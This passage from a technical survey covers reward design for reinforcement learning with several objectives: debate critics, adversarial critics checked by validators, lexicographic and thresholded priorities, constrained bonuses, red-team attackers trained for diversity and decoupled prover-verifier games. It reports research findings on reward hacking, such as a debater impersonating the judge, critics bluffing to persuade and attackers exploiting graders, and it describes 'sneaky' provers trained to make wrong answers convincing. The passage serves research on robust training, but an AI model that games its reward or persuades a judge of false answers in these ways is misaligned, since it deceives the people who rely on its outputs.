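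*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the work by Elasky and colleagues, reports that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge treated criticism as a reason to check. If the judge simply trusts the critic, the critic has a stronger incentive to sound certain.

### Paying only for flaws that exist

Another option is to stop rewarding the critic for persuasion. Kenton and colleagues tried a partial version, in which they froze Alice and rewarded Bob, the critic, for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether for or against Alice. Bob learned slowly, but learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing that directly. This suggests that Bob could recognise errors but had difficulty persuading the judge. They suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade.

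*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, removes the judge from the critic's reward. A generator writes a biography or a program, and the critic identifies one specific suspected error. An external validator then checks that claim. If the validator confirms the error, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

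The payoffs have the same form as r and 1 − r, but eloquence no longer affects them. For biographies, the critic gives a reason, a sentence number and a statement of the supposed error in at most eight words. The validator checks that the statement appears in that sentence, so the critic cannot invent a claim and then refute it, and then looks for support in Wikipedia. For programs, the critic supplies a test input. The validator runs a reference solution on it to confirm that the input is valid and find the expected output, then runs the generator's program on the same input. The critic earns nothing for a bluff, a quibble or an invalid test, regardless of its length or tone.

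After training, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 generator got 88.9% of the factual claims right in its eight-sentence biographies. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and used 5.7 times as many checks. Training on a fixed reward model reached 72.3%. In programming, the gains over the strongest alternative averaged less than one percentage point.

Wu and colleagues also tested the parts of the method on a four-billion-parameter model.

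| Training setup | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Real validator, critic does not learn | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Real validator, critic learns | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

With random verdicts, the generator became slightly worse than before training, so the critic is useful only if something reliable checks its claims. In the last two rows, the generator trained against a fixed critic has the higher share of correct facts, but partly because it stated fewer facts. Wu and colleagues regard this as an artificial improvement. That is reasonable if the aim is an informative biography, but training against a fixed critic would be the better choice if the aim were only to avoid errors.

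A fixed critic also becomes easier to evade. In programming, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a learning critic stayed above 39%. The effect on the final programs was small. On the HumanEval benchmark, they scored 92.1% with the fixed critic and 93.3% with the learning critic, a difference of about two problems out of 164.

The results of *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) seem to point the other way. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming and formal-proof problems, adding a critic made it harder for weak solutions to win, but selecting stronger critiques did not measurably help. If that held in training, designers could leave the critic untrained, so it would not learn to bluff.

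But Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiments, and selection can only choose among solutions the model already writes. In real training, the generator can adapt to a fixed critic, as it did in RLAC. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

RLAC is limited to claims that something other than a persuadable judge can check, such as claims about birthplaces or test inputs. In its current form, it would not work for judging whether a research plan is sensible, which is closer to the kind of question people proposed debate for. The validator can also be wrong, because its reference programs came from another model and the tests used to select them contained errors. A critic could learn to exploit the validator's errors, though it would have to do so through its claims rather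 than its tone.

### Which of these failures are crowding out

Most of the failures in debate are not crowding out, because they arose from the judge's verdict itself and not from an auxiliary reward.

| What happened | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alice impersonated the judge | Reward hacking | The verdict was the main reward, and adding a critic reduced the problem. |
| Bob won with long critiques | Reward hacking that an auxiliary penalty prevented | The problem appeared without the word penalty and subsided with it. |
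| Critics condemned correct proposals | Reward hacking | The critic earned its reward for persuading the judge, with no separate reward for style. |
| Numbered steps lowered accuracy | Probable crowding out | The same single-player training did better without the format rule. |
| Word limits shortened explanations | Possible crowding out, not observed | Accuracy was similar at all three limits and collapsed without one. |

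The numbered steps are only a probable case because it is unclear whether the model was earning its reward from the format term. Separate curves for the format penalty and the judge's verdict would help settle this. If the penalty disappeared early and the verdict kept rising while accuracy fell, the format was mainly helping Alice fool the judge.

The word limit could still crowd out correctness on other tasks. A designer could test for this by raising the limit until the judge's verdicts become less reliable, then checking whether accuracy improved before that point. In DeepMind's experiments, accuracy did not improve between limits of 50 and 150 words, which suggests that the limit did little to reduce accuracy on similar problems.

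## Strict priority, thresholds and constraints

The word limit in DeepMind's debates penalised length only beyond a set point, and other methods similarly limit the trade between two rewards. In a weighted sum, enough style can make up for any loss of success. Ranking success above style rules out this trade, while setting a minimum for success allows it only until success falls to that minimum.

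The three attacker policies from the earlier example, A, B and C, have success rates of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and style scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. A weighted sum selected A or B depending on the weight, and a plain product selected C.

| Rule | Policies that qualify | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest success, with style only breaking ties | A | A |
| Success of at least 0.25, then most style | A and C | C |
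| Success of at least 0.5, then most style | A | A |
| Success within 0.35 of the best, then most style | A and C | C |

None of these rules selects B, the policy that hardly ever succeeds. The choice between A and C depends on where the designer sets the limit.

### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

Researchers call a strict order of goals lexicographic, after the way a dictionary sorts words: the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the best policy by elimination. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected totals of the first and second rewards under policy π. The first round keeps the policies

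Π₁ = {π : J₁(π) ≥ max J₁ − ε₁}

and the second keeps those policies in Π₁ whose J₂ is within ε₂ of the highest J₂ in Π₁. Further rewards continue the process. Under strict priority, every ε is zero.

Their first algorithm learns a separate estimate, Qᵢ(s, a), of the future total of each reward i after action a in state s. Apart from occasional random exploration, the agent chooses an action as follows:

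1. It starts with every available action.
2. It removes the actions whose Q₁ is more than a tolerance τ below the best.
3. It repeats this with Q₂ among the remaining actions, then with any further rewards.
4. It picks at random from whatever is left.

The learning rule has to follow the same order. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent's next action will be the best one for the reward being learned. The lexicographic version assumes it will be the best of the actions left after the higher-priority rounds, because the agent will not take the others.

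Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in finite tasks with bounded rewards, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The tolerance must also be positive but smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions in the same state. This presumably means the smallest nonzero gap, because no positive tolerance could meet the condition when two actions tie, and ties are the only case where a second reward matters under strict priority. Skalse and colleagues call the condition "quite strong" because designers generally cannot know the gap in advance.

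They also give a weaker guarantee that holds for any tolerance τ. In the long run, the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ) below its maximum, where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss can be as large as 1, which equals a whole success if the reward for success is 1. The loss can be this large because the agent can give up a little at every step. When a complete text counts as one action, there are no later steps, so the loss is at most τ.

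Strict priority needs a tolerance because measured success rates are noisy. Suppose two kinds of attack each succeed 60% of the time, and the attacker tries each 16 times. The two measured rates will be equal only about 14% of the time, and with 1,000 tries each, less than 2% of the time. Without a tolerance, a strict rule would therefore usually choose between the two kinds by chance, and style would rarely count. But with 16 tries each, the difference between the measured rates has a standard deviation of about 0.17. A tolerance wide enough to cover most of this noise also lets through policies that are actually worse, as the last row of the table shows.

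### Priority through a changing weight

The second algorithm of Skalse and colleagues is closer to language-model training because it adjusts the policy directly. It first raises the primary score K₁. On a slower schedule, it raises the secondary score K₂ while requiring K₁ to stay within τ of the level k₁ that it has reached. It turns this requirement into a term in the objective:

K₂ + λ(K₁ − k₁ + τ)

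The weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier that the algorithm adjusts during training. The algorithm raises λ when K₁ falls below the permitted minimum, so that the primary score counts for more, and lowers it, though never below zero, when K₁ is above that minimum.

Each update is therefore still a weighted sum, but the first reward takes priority because the schedule shrinks the second reward's weight towards zero relative to the first's. Skalse and colleagues prove that the method has the same convergence guarantee as the algorithm it builds on, up to a margin that depends on what the network can represent. However, the shrinking weight would not protect attack success under GRPO, because the weight cancels out in any group where every attack fails.

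The experiments used three simulated tasks with a safety cost as the first priority and task reward as the second. Each method had ten runs per task.

- In CartSafe, the agent earns more for holding a pole higher and incurs a cost if its cart leaves a safe region. The value-based method was fairly safe and earned about as much as agents trained without a safety constraint. The policy-gradient versions reduced the cost further but earned less.
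- In GridNav, the agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares and moves in a random direction 10% of the time. The value-based method was the safest of all but earned no reward. The policy-gradient versions earned the most, and were about as safe as two of the three competing methods.
- In Intersection, the agent drives through dense traffic. Every method had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but still learned to earn more reward.

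GridNav shows how strict priority can leave the lower-priority goal largely unmet. A random move can push the agent onto an unsafe square, so travelling near one always carries some risk, and strict priority accepts no extra risk for any amount of reward. The policy-gradient versions have the same ideal policy, so they may have earned more reward only because they followed the priority order less exactly.

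Skalse and colleagues describe the Intersection result as failing gracefully, since the agent improves on the second goal when the first is too hard. This would be a poor outcome in red teaming, because an attacker that could not beat its defender would learn to improve the style of attacks that still fail.

### Treating good enough as equal

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study a rule that gives the lower-priority goal more influence. The designer sets a threshold for each goal except the last, and any value above a threshold counts as equal to it. With a success threshold of t, the rule compares policies on min(success, t) and breaks ties on style. At t = 0.25, A and C tie on success and C wins on style. At t = 0.7, no policy reaches the threshold, so the rule selects A, which comes closest, whereas a hard minimum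 would rule out every policy.

A threshold differs from the slack that Skalse and colleagues use. Tercan and Prabhu compare arriving within 30 minutes (a threshold) with arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time (a slack). The designer has to know what level is achievable to set a threshold, whereas a slack adapts to the task but requires the algorithm to work out the best possible result.

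Thresholds are difficult to combine with Q-learning. The usual update relies on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Tercan and Prabhu explain that this equation does not hold for thresholded goals. They demonstrate the consequences in a small maze, where the first goal is to reach the exit, rewarded only on arrival, and the second is to avoid bad tiles.

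If the algorithm discounts later rewards, an action several steps from the exit is worth less than the exit reward, so only the final step meets a threshold set at that reward. Before that step, the agent still counts the first goal as unmet, so it takes the shortest route and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action that leaves the exit reachable meets the threshold, so the agent never has a reason to go to the exit. Earlier research had found another failure in tasks where the first goal gives rewards along the way, because the algorithm cannot account for rewards the agent has already received.

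This problem does not arise for an attacker that writes one prompt and stops, because there are no later states to value. It could return for attackers that hold long conversations, or for agents that take many steps before the outcome is known.

Tercan and Prabhu propose changing the direction of the policy update instead. Their algorithm works on the first goal that is below its threshold. If the update would harm a more important goal, the algorithm turns it towards the direction that improves that goal. An adjustable angle determines how cautious this correction is. They prove that the more important goals don't get worse if the goals are smooth and concave and the steps are small enough.

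In a maze task, 7 of 10 runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time when avoiding bad tiles was the first priority, but only 4 of 10 did when reaching the exit came first. Tercan and Prabhu suggest that the method may be sensitive to noise in the estimated updates. That would be a serious drawback in language-model training, where each update depends on a small sample of outputs.

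### A bonus that may not cost task reward

Designers often want a bonus only because it helps a model learn its main task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, turn this intention into a rule called extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation. Extrinsic reward is the reward for the task, and intrinsic reward is a bonus, in this case for visiting unfamiliar situations. The agent maximises their sum, subject to

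J_E(π_mixed) = max J_E

where J_E is the expected task reward and π_mixed is the policy trained on both rewards. The bonus can influence the choice only between policies that do equally well on the task. For the three attackers, this rule selects A.

Nobody knows the maximum task reward in advance, so the method trains a second policy, π_task, on task reward alone and uses the reward it earns as an estimate. The method alternates between improving π_task with data collected by π_mixed and improving π_mixed with data collected by π_task, and it switches when its objective stops improving. Reusing data this way saves time but assumes that the two policies behave similarly.

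A multiplier α, which is never negative, controls the strength of the bonus. The mixed policy trains on

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

and after each stage that trains the mixed policy, the method updates α by approximately

α ← α − β[J_E(π_mixed) − J_E(π_task)]

where β is a step size. If the mixed policy earns 2 points less than the task-only policy and β is 0.1, α rises by 0.2. When α reaches 4, the bonus has one-fifth of its original weight relative to the task reward. If the mixed policy does better than the task-only one, α falls and the bonus regains influence.

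This resembles the basic test for crowding out, except that the comparison is repeated throughout training and used to correct the weight. The task-only policy is not an independent control, though, because it learns partly from data that the mixed policy collected.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game, and estimated the probability that one method would outscore another on a game. A curiosity bonus with a fixed weight had a 0.49 probability of outscoring no bonus, so on average it did not help. With the constraint, the probability rose to 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67). The constrained method also had a 0.59 probability of outscoring a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose over time, but in some it fell, which a schedule that only fades the bonus could not have allowed for.

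On the games where curiosity helps, the constrained method scored about as well as the best fixed-weight version, averaging 436 compared with 427, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty. Another method kept the two policies similar but had no constraint, and it did no better than the fixed-weight version when each was compared with training without a bonus. This suggests that the constraint itself produced much of the gain. The gains were less consistent with a different curiosity bonus, possibly because the starting value of α and the step size needed retuning.

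Chen and colleagues suggest that the method could also balance other kinds of auxiliary reward. In red teaming, it would require training two attackers, and it would offer little protection until one of them succeeded. If both have a success rate of zero, the constraint is satisfied and α does not change, so the bonus determines what the attacker learns.

*CIM* (Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022) reverses the arrangement. The agent maximises the exploration bonus alone, subject to a minimum task reward slightly higher than its latest result. With a multiplier of 1.1, for example, a latest result of 0.20 gives a new minimum of 0.22. Removing this adaptive constraint made performance worse on simulated control tasks. However, an agent with no task reward has a minimum of zero, which any behaviour satisfies. This is useful for exploring a maze, but in an adversarial game an attacker would no longer have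 to pursue its main goal as soon as the defender blocked every attack.

### A success floor for red-team attackers

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a red-teaming attacker to maximise diversity, under the constraint that the average unsafe score of the target's responses reaches a chosen floor. A second constraint keeps the attacks readable. Zhao and colleagues argue that an attack scoring 0.96 is hardly more useful than one scoring 0.83, so rewarding the difference only narrows the search.

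They compared this attacker with an attacker trained only for success and a curiosity-driven attacker that gave success a fixed weight. The main target was a small GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions. They tuned the fixed weights to produce similar success rates, and measured diversity only among successful attacks. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Success | Diversity of wording | Diversity of meaning |
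|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.885 | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Fixed weight 1.0 | 0.868 | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| Floor 0.9 | 0.869 | 0.746 | 0.378 |
| Fixed weight 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.802 | 0.363 |
| Floor 0.7 | 0.686 | 0.834 | 0.391 |
| Fixed weight 0.3 | 0.444 | 0.829 | 0.355 |
| Floor 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.843 | 0.402 |

At similar success rates, the constrained attacker was more diverse on both measures. Its success rate also stayed close to the floor, with a standard deviation across runs of at most 0.007, compared with 0.013 to 0.055 for the fixed weights. A designer can therefore decide before training how much success to give up for diversity.

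Part of the gain in diversity came from a better diversity reward. Zhao and colleagues compared each attack with its 16 nearest predecessors instead of the whole history, which stops an attacker from repeating one unusual attack. When they gave the fixed-weight attacker the same reward, its diversity of meaning rose from 0.355 to 0.387, at a success rate of 0.481. The constrained attacker scored 0.402 at about the same success rate. By this measure, about two-thirds of the improvement came from the new diversity reward and the remainder from the rest of the method.

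The constrained attacker also kept more of its success when a classifier not used in training graded the attacks, which suggests that it had exploited the original grader less. Against the tougher Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models, the fixed-weight attacker's success fell sharply, while the constrained attacker could still reach Zhao and colleagues' target success rate. In Padmakumar and colleagues' runs, a fixed diversity term sometimes led to collapse. A multiplier that rises when success falls might have helped there too, but they did not test one.

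If an attacker can mix policies, a floor of 0.25 on average success no longer selects C. Using A on 30% of prompts and B on 70% gives exactly 0.25 success and a style score of 0.69, compared with 0.5 for C. A Lagrange multiplier also fails to select C, because it turns the objective back into a weighted sum, which never favours C. The multiplier rises when training settles on B, because success is below the floor, and falls when training settles on A, because success is above it. The policy may therefore alternate between A and B, and the result depends on when training stops.

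Mixing does little harm if a red team can discard the failed attacks, but it is more dangerous for a defender. A defender required to be safe 95% of the time on average could meet that floor while failing against every attack of one rare kind. Separate floors for different kinds of attack would prevent this, at least for the kinds the designers know about.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds Lagrangian constraints to GRPO and normalises the multipliers so that one constraint can dominate the update if necessary without destabilising training. But when every attack in a group fails, the success reward gives the update no direction, whatever its multiplier. The multiplier can then at most reduce the influence of the other rewards, and only if the algorithm applies the weights after normalising each reward.

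### Priority in language-model training

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) presents a method that can learn even from groups in which every output fails. It first trains specialist models for different rewards, such as correct reasoning and conciseness. A student model then writes answers, and the method checks each answer against the goals in order of priority. The first goal the answer fails determines which specialist corrects it, and the student learns to match that specialist's probabilities for each token. If an answer passes every check, the method leaves the student almost unchanged.

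The correctness check is absolute, so a wrong answer fails even when every other answer in the group is also wrong. Jang and colleagues point out that a check based on advantages would miss this case because all the advantages are zero. A second step removes any part of a lower-priority specialist's correction that opposes a higher-priority specialist.

The method was tested on a mathematics model with about 30 billion parameters. With four specialists, the student kept about 90% of the specialist's gain in accuracy, compared with about 57% for the next best method. With two specialists, it kept the full gains in accuracy and reasoning quality, and 46.9% of the gain in conciseness, so the lower-priority goal still improved, though less than it could have. Sending answers to random specialists did worse, so the benefit did not come just from having several teachers.

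Jang and colleagues describe the method as a local heuristic that does not guarantee lexicographic optimality for the whole policy. The method also needs a specialist that is already good at the main task. Such a specialist may be realistic in mathematics, but a red-team attacker facing a defender that blocks everything may have no successful specialist to copy.

A reward can also carry the name lexicographic without putting the primary goals first. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a four-billion-parameter model to write research proposals, which a judge marks on nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary, such as feasibility and a sound method, and four are secondary, such as writing and length. If P and S are the numbers of primary and secondary criteria that a proposal meets, the printed formula is

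reward = P if P ≥ 4, otherwise P + S

The next table compares this with 5P + S, a simple alternative in which one more primary criterion always outweighs all four secondary ones.

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Printed reward | 5P + S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Under the printed formula, a proposal that meets three primary criteria and all the secondary ones earns more than one that meets all nine criteria. Meeting a fourth primary criterion would lower the first proposal's reward from 7 to 4. According to the accompanying explanation, which matches the formula, the full sum gives a denser reward early in training, and the primary sum takes over once nearly all the primary criteria are met. Unless the training code differed from the paper, the reward did not enforce the intended order.

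The results in *EvoIdeator* only weakly support its claim that strict priority caused the model's weaker scores for innovation and length. After one round of feedback, the trained model met the length rule 18% of the time, compared with 33% for the untrained model, but its innovation score rose from 0.41 to 0.47. On average, the trained model's first drafts met only about 1.5 of the five primary criteria, and its revisions met about 3.2. If the judge used in training gave similar marks, most proposals fell under the second part of the formula, where all nine criteria count equally.

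Even 5P + S gives strict priority only between individual proposals. A policy that meets 0.1 fewer primary criteria on average loses 0.5 points, but it gains 1 point if it also meets one more secondary criterion on average.

### Moving opponents and starved goals

A fixed floor is difficult to maintain against an opponent that learns. Suppose an attacker must succeed 25% of the time, but the defender improves until the best attacker can manage only 20%. The multiplier then keeps rising, and diversity loses almost all its influence just when the attacker most needs new kinds of attack. If the multiplier changes by 0.1 times the shortfall at each step, it gains 5 over 1,000 steps. If the attacker then finds a weakness and succeeds 60% of the time, the multiplier takes about 140 more steps to return to its old value. Against a weak defender, the attacker meets the floor easily and has no incentive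 to succeed more often.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this difficulty because their targets did not learn while the attacker trained. When both players learn, a relative limit seems more suitable, such as requiring the attacker to do nearly as well as a second attacker trained only for success against the same defender. If the defender improves, both attackers' results should fall, so the comparison remains meaningful. However, the second attacker requires extra training, and both attackers' results are noisy.

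Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-gated reward had poor training dynamics, which suggests that ranking one player's goals correctly may not be enough for the game as a whole to train well.

Strict priority would also do little to preserve variety in attacks. In Tava's experiments, success-only training narrowed the attacks, and those with a common opening succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often. Using diversity only to break ties would probably not have prevented the narrowing, because a strict rule would favour the common opening however much diversity was lost. A team that needs variety should either use a threshold and accept some loss of success, or make the number of different successful attacks the primary objective.

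## Staged training and separate models

Floors and priority rules limit how much of the primary objective a policy can give up, but one policy still has to pursue both goals at once. Objective separation gives the goals to different models or to different stages of training. (Reward-decoupled normalisation is something else, since one model still learns from every reward and only the scaling is separate.)

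### A solver and a translator

In the ordinary prover-verifier game, the helpful prover had to find an answer and make it convincing in the same text, and it lost a lot of accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee divide this work between two models. They first train a solver that earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, then freeze it so that later training cannot make it less accurate. The second model, a translator, reads the problem and the solver's working and writes a new solution that should be easy to check and end in the same answer.

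As in the original game, the translator also has a sneaky role, in which it writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. A verifier learns from both roles.

Kim and Lee also loosen the definition of completeness but leave soundness unchanged. In the original game, completeness required the prover to be correct on every problem. Their version requires the verifier to accept a translation whenever its answer is correct, so a system can make mistakes and still count as checkable.

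The theoretical reward meets the same two conditions as before, except that the faithful translator fits its role by repeating the solver's answer, right or wrong. Kim and Lee prove that if the verifier commits first, the game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and both completeness and soundness hold. The proof follows the one for the original game, except that a faithful translator that has changed the solver's answer gains by restoring it rather than by finding the correct one. The theorem does not establish how often the solver is right.

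### The translator's reward

The translator writes four versions of each solution. The verifier scores them, and Kim and Lee rescale the four scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the reward for a rescaled score v in each case, with two example values.

| Translation | Sneaky role | Faithful role, solver right | Faithful role, solver wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not fit the role | −2 | −2 | −2 |
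| Fits the role, v at or below 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Fits the role, v = 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Fits the role, v = 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |

The last column discourages the translator from making a wrong answer as persuasive as possible, but it does not reward an unconvincing translation. With four versions, v cannot exceed about 1.7, so the penalty for an above-average score is always smaller than the 2-point penalty for a below-average one. When the solver is wrong, the translator therefore does best by being only slightly more convincing than average.

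The translator isn't told whether the solver is right. If the solver is right with probability p, an above-average translation earns (2p − 1)v on average, as under the signed reward in the original game. The solver's accuracy on the test problems is 0.57, which gives an average of only 0.14v. The translator therefore has a strong incentive to be persuasive only where it can identify that the solver is probably right.

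This reward breaks both conditions of the theorem, because a faithful but unconvincing translation earns no more than an unfaithful one, and a higher verifier score can lower the reward. The theorem supports the general design but does not cover the game Kim and Lee trained.

### Accuracy without a test of legibility

On 1,024 grade-school problems, the trained solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, and the solver and translator together were right 56.9% of the time, a difference of about one problem. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The ordinary game reached 22.3% accuracy. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first.

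Separation clearly protected accuracy here. But the translator could stay accurate by copying the answer, so this result is little evidence that its solutions were easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people, but they observed that the translations became shorter and more structured. They give one example, about a library that lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. The last translator works out that 42 × 3 = 126 and then gives the total as 168. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same two steps and answers 126. The faithful version is shorter than the solver's own working, but it omits the addition, which is the only step that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one.

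A faithful translator also explains wrong answers, which were about 43% of all answers in this test. A sound verifier would reject them all, but a person might find a tidy explanation of a wrong answer harder to fault than the solver's original working.

"Faithful" refers only to the final answer. The translator is instructed to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward does not depend on whether it does, so the explanation may not reflect how the solver reached its answer. This is acceptable if readers only need a proof they can check, but it is a more serious problem if they want to know why a model reached its decision, for example because they suspect that it guessed or exploited an error in a test.

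The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because the translator started from a complete worked solution while the ordinary prover could not reason before writing. A fairer baseline would let one model reason privately before it writes, which might remove much of the tax without a second model. The solver and translator were old and weak by current standards. On harder problems, a translator might not understand the solver's working well enough to rewrite it.

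### Bonuses that fade

Designers who want to keep a single model can emphasize different objectives at different stages of training. An exploration bonus is most useful before the policy has found anything that works, so one option is to start with a large bonus and reduce it as training proceeds.

*CDE* (2025) tested this on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learning mathematics, with a bonus for answers to which the model assigned low probability. *AlphaSAGE* (2025), which searches for formulas that predict stock returns, gradually reduced its rewards for structure and novelty. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) instead tightened a length limit from 256 tokens to 87. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) and *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gradually reduced hints in the prompt, which raises a similar question about timing.

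| Work | What changes over time | Best schedule | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CDE* | Exploration bonus | Staircase, 50.6% | Cosine 49.7%, linear 48.7%, constant 48.2% |
| *AlphaSAGE* | Structure and novelty rewards | Linear | Exponential similar, constant worse |
| *Train Long, Think Short* | Length limit | Linear, 60.0% | Exponential 57.9% |
| *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* | Share of prompts with hints | Linear | Cosine and exponential about 5 points lower |
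| *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* | Grading criteria given as hints | S-shaped | Linear and power curves worse, constant much worse |

A constant schedule did worst in every experiment that included one. In *CDE*, the constant bonus gave the same average accuracy as no bonus, so the bonus helped only when it faded. No fading schedule was consistently best. The staircase in *CDE* kept the bonus strong early and then removed it abruptly, whereas smoother changes worked better in the hint experiments. Most of the differences are small enough that repeated runs might change the ranking.

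A bonus that starts too high can still hurt performance. *CURIO* (2026) tested several starting weights for a curiosity bonus on six discovery tasks, and the largest weight did worse than no bonus on some tasks.

Under ordinary GRPO, fading out the auxiliary reward also has no effect on groups in which every attack fails, because normalizing rewards within the group cancels the auxiliary reward's weight until that weight reaches zero.

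Once the weight reaches zero, the primary reward alone again determines which policy is best, but the model may not be able to return to it. For example, Wang's collapsed household agents still had a zero success rate after Wang removed the cause of the collapse. Bahrpeyma describes a method with a stronger guarantee, Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping. It leaves the reward unchanged and uses advice to influence the agent's choice of actions, gradually reducing that influence to zero. Under the method's conditions, the agent converges to an optimal policy even if the advice was misleading.

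Even potential-based shaping can lose its guarantee if the designer simply multiplies it by a fading weight. Suppose a step forward raises the potential from 0 to 3, a step back lowers it to 0 again, and the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 between the two steps. Without discounting, the agent gains 3 and loses only 1.5, so it profits from going back and forth. Bahrpeyma's correction is to multiply each potential by the weight in force when the agent is in that state:

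F = γ · w_{k+1} · Φ(s′) − w_k · Φ(s)

where w_k is the weight at step k. The agent now gains 1.5 on the way forward and loses 1.5 on the way back. The problem does not arise if the weight changes only between episodes.

A designer could also adjust the bonus's weight according to measured performance instead of training time. This can reveal that the bonus is doing harm, but none of the 21 dynamic shaping methods that Bahrpeyma counts both adjusts the weight this way and guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

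### Rewards added after the skill is learned

Rewards for brevity, smoothness or low energy use are often easiest to earn before a policy can do its task. A robot penalized for using energy, for instance, can avoid the penalty by standing still. Designers may therefore want to introduce these rewards late in training.

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, trained simulated robots on the reward

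(1 − w) · task reward + w · auxiliary reward

with w at zero in the first stage. The second stage began automatically when the task reward levelled off, provided it had risen to at least 1.5 times what a random policy earned, and w then rose gradually to its target. On four manipulation tasks with a target of 0.25, this schedule reached 97.6% success, compared with 62.1% for training on the full reward from the start. On a navigation task, averaged over three targets, it reached 65.8% against 52.4%.

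The timing of the switch mattered little as long as the first stage was long enough. Switching after 250,000 steps worked less well than switching after 500,000 or a million, but better than using the full reward throughout. Raising w gradually was only slightly better than raising it at once.

Older work found the same problem with training on all the rewards at once. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (2021) reports that some robots trained from scratch on a combined reward almost never succeeded, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) describes agents that got stuck satisfying only the constraints. But training in stages doesn't always solve the problem. Freitag and colleagues mention a three-stage curriculum for autonomous trucks that was largely ineffective.

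Their own schedule also failed when the auxiliary weight was high. At w = 0.75, both methods ended with almost no success on the manipulation tasks. Staging can help a policy learn the task, but the reward in the final stage still determines which behaviour scores highest. In the earlier red-teaming example, an attacker that had perfectly learned the successful policy A would get more reward by switching to the stylish policy B once the style weight passed 5/7. It would then lose the skill it had learned in the first stage. Keeping the primary reward in the second stage and limiting the auxiliary weight both reduce this risk, but the designer still needs to measure the primary objective after the switch. Freezing the first model, as Kim and Lee do with the solver, prevents forgetting.

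Freitag and colleagues could also reuse stored experience from the first stage by recalculating its reward with the new weight, because their kind of algorithm can learn from old data. GRPO usually trains on fresh outputs, so a language model has to retain the earlier skill in its parameters.

In language models, the clearest evidence comes from length penalties. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) applied the same penalty to two checkpoints of a model. Reinforcement learning with the penalty made the checkpoint from 50,000 pretraining iterations both accurate and brief. It failed from an earlier checkpoint because the model had not yet learned to solve the problem in medium-length answers. Without a penalty, even a checkpoint from 5,000 iterations learned to solve the problem with long answers.

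*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to delay length penalties. If each token reduces the reward by λ, the reward is highest at the length where one more token adds only λ to accuracy. The model stops there, even though longer reasoning would still raise accuracy. The paper proposes rewarding length at first and penalising it only once validation accuracy has stabilised. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise trains for accuracy first and conciseness second, and the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that applies the penalty only after the model meets a target accuracy.

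Turning on a style reward permanently is risky when the opponent keeps learning. An attacker might learn to beat the current defender, start receiving the style reward, and then face a better defender that blocks every attack. The style reward would still be on, so attacks would differ in reward only because of their style.

*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) uses a weight that can fall again. It multiplies the second reward f by the current task reward r divided by its maximum, so the total is

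r + (r / r_max) · f = r · (1 + f / r_max)

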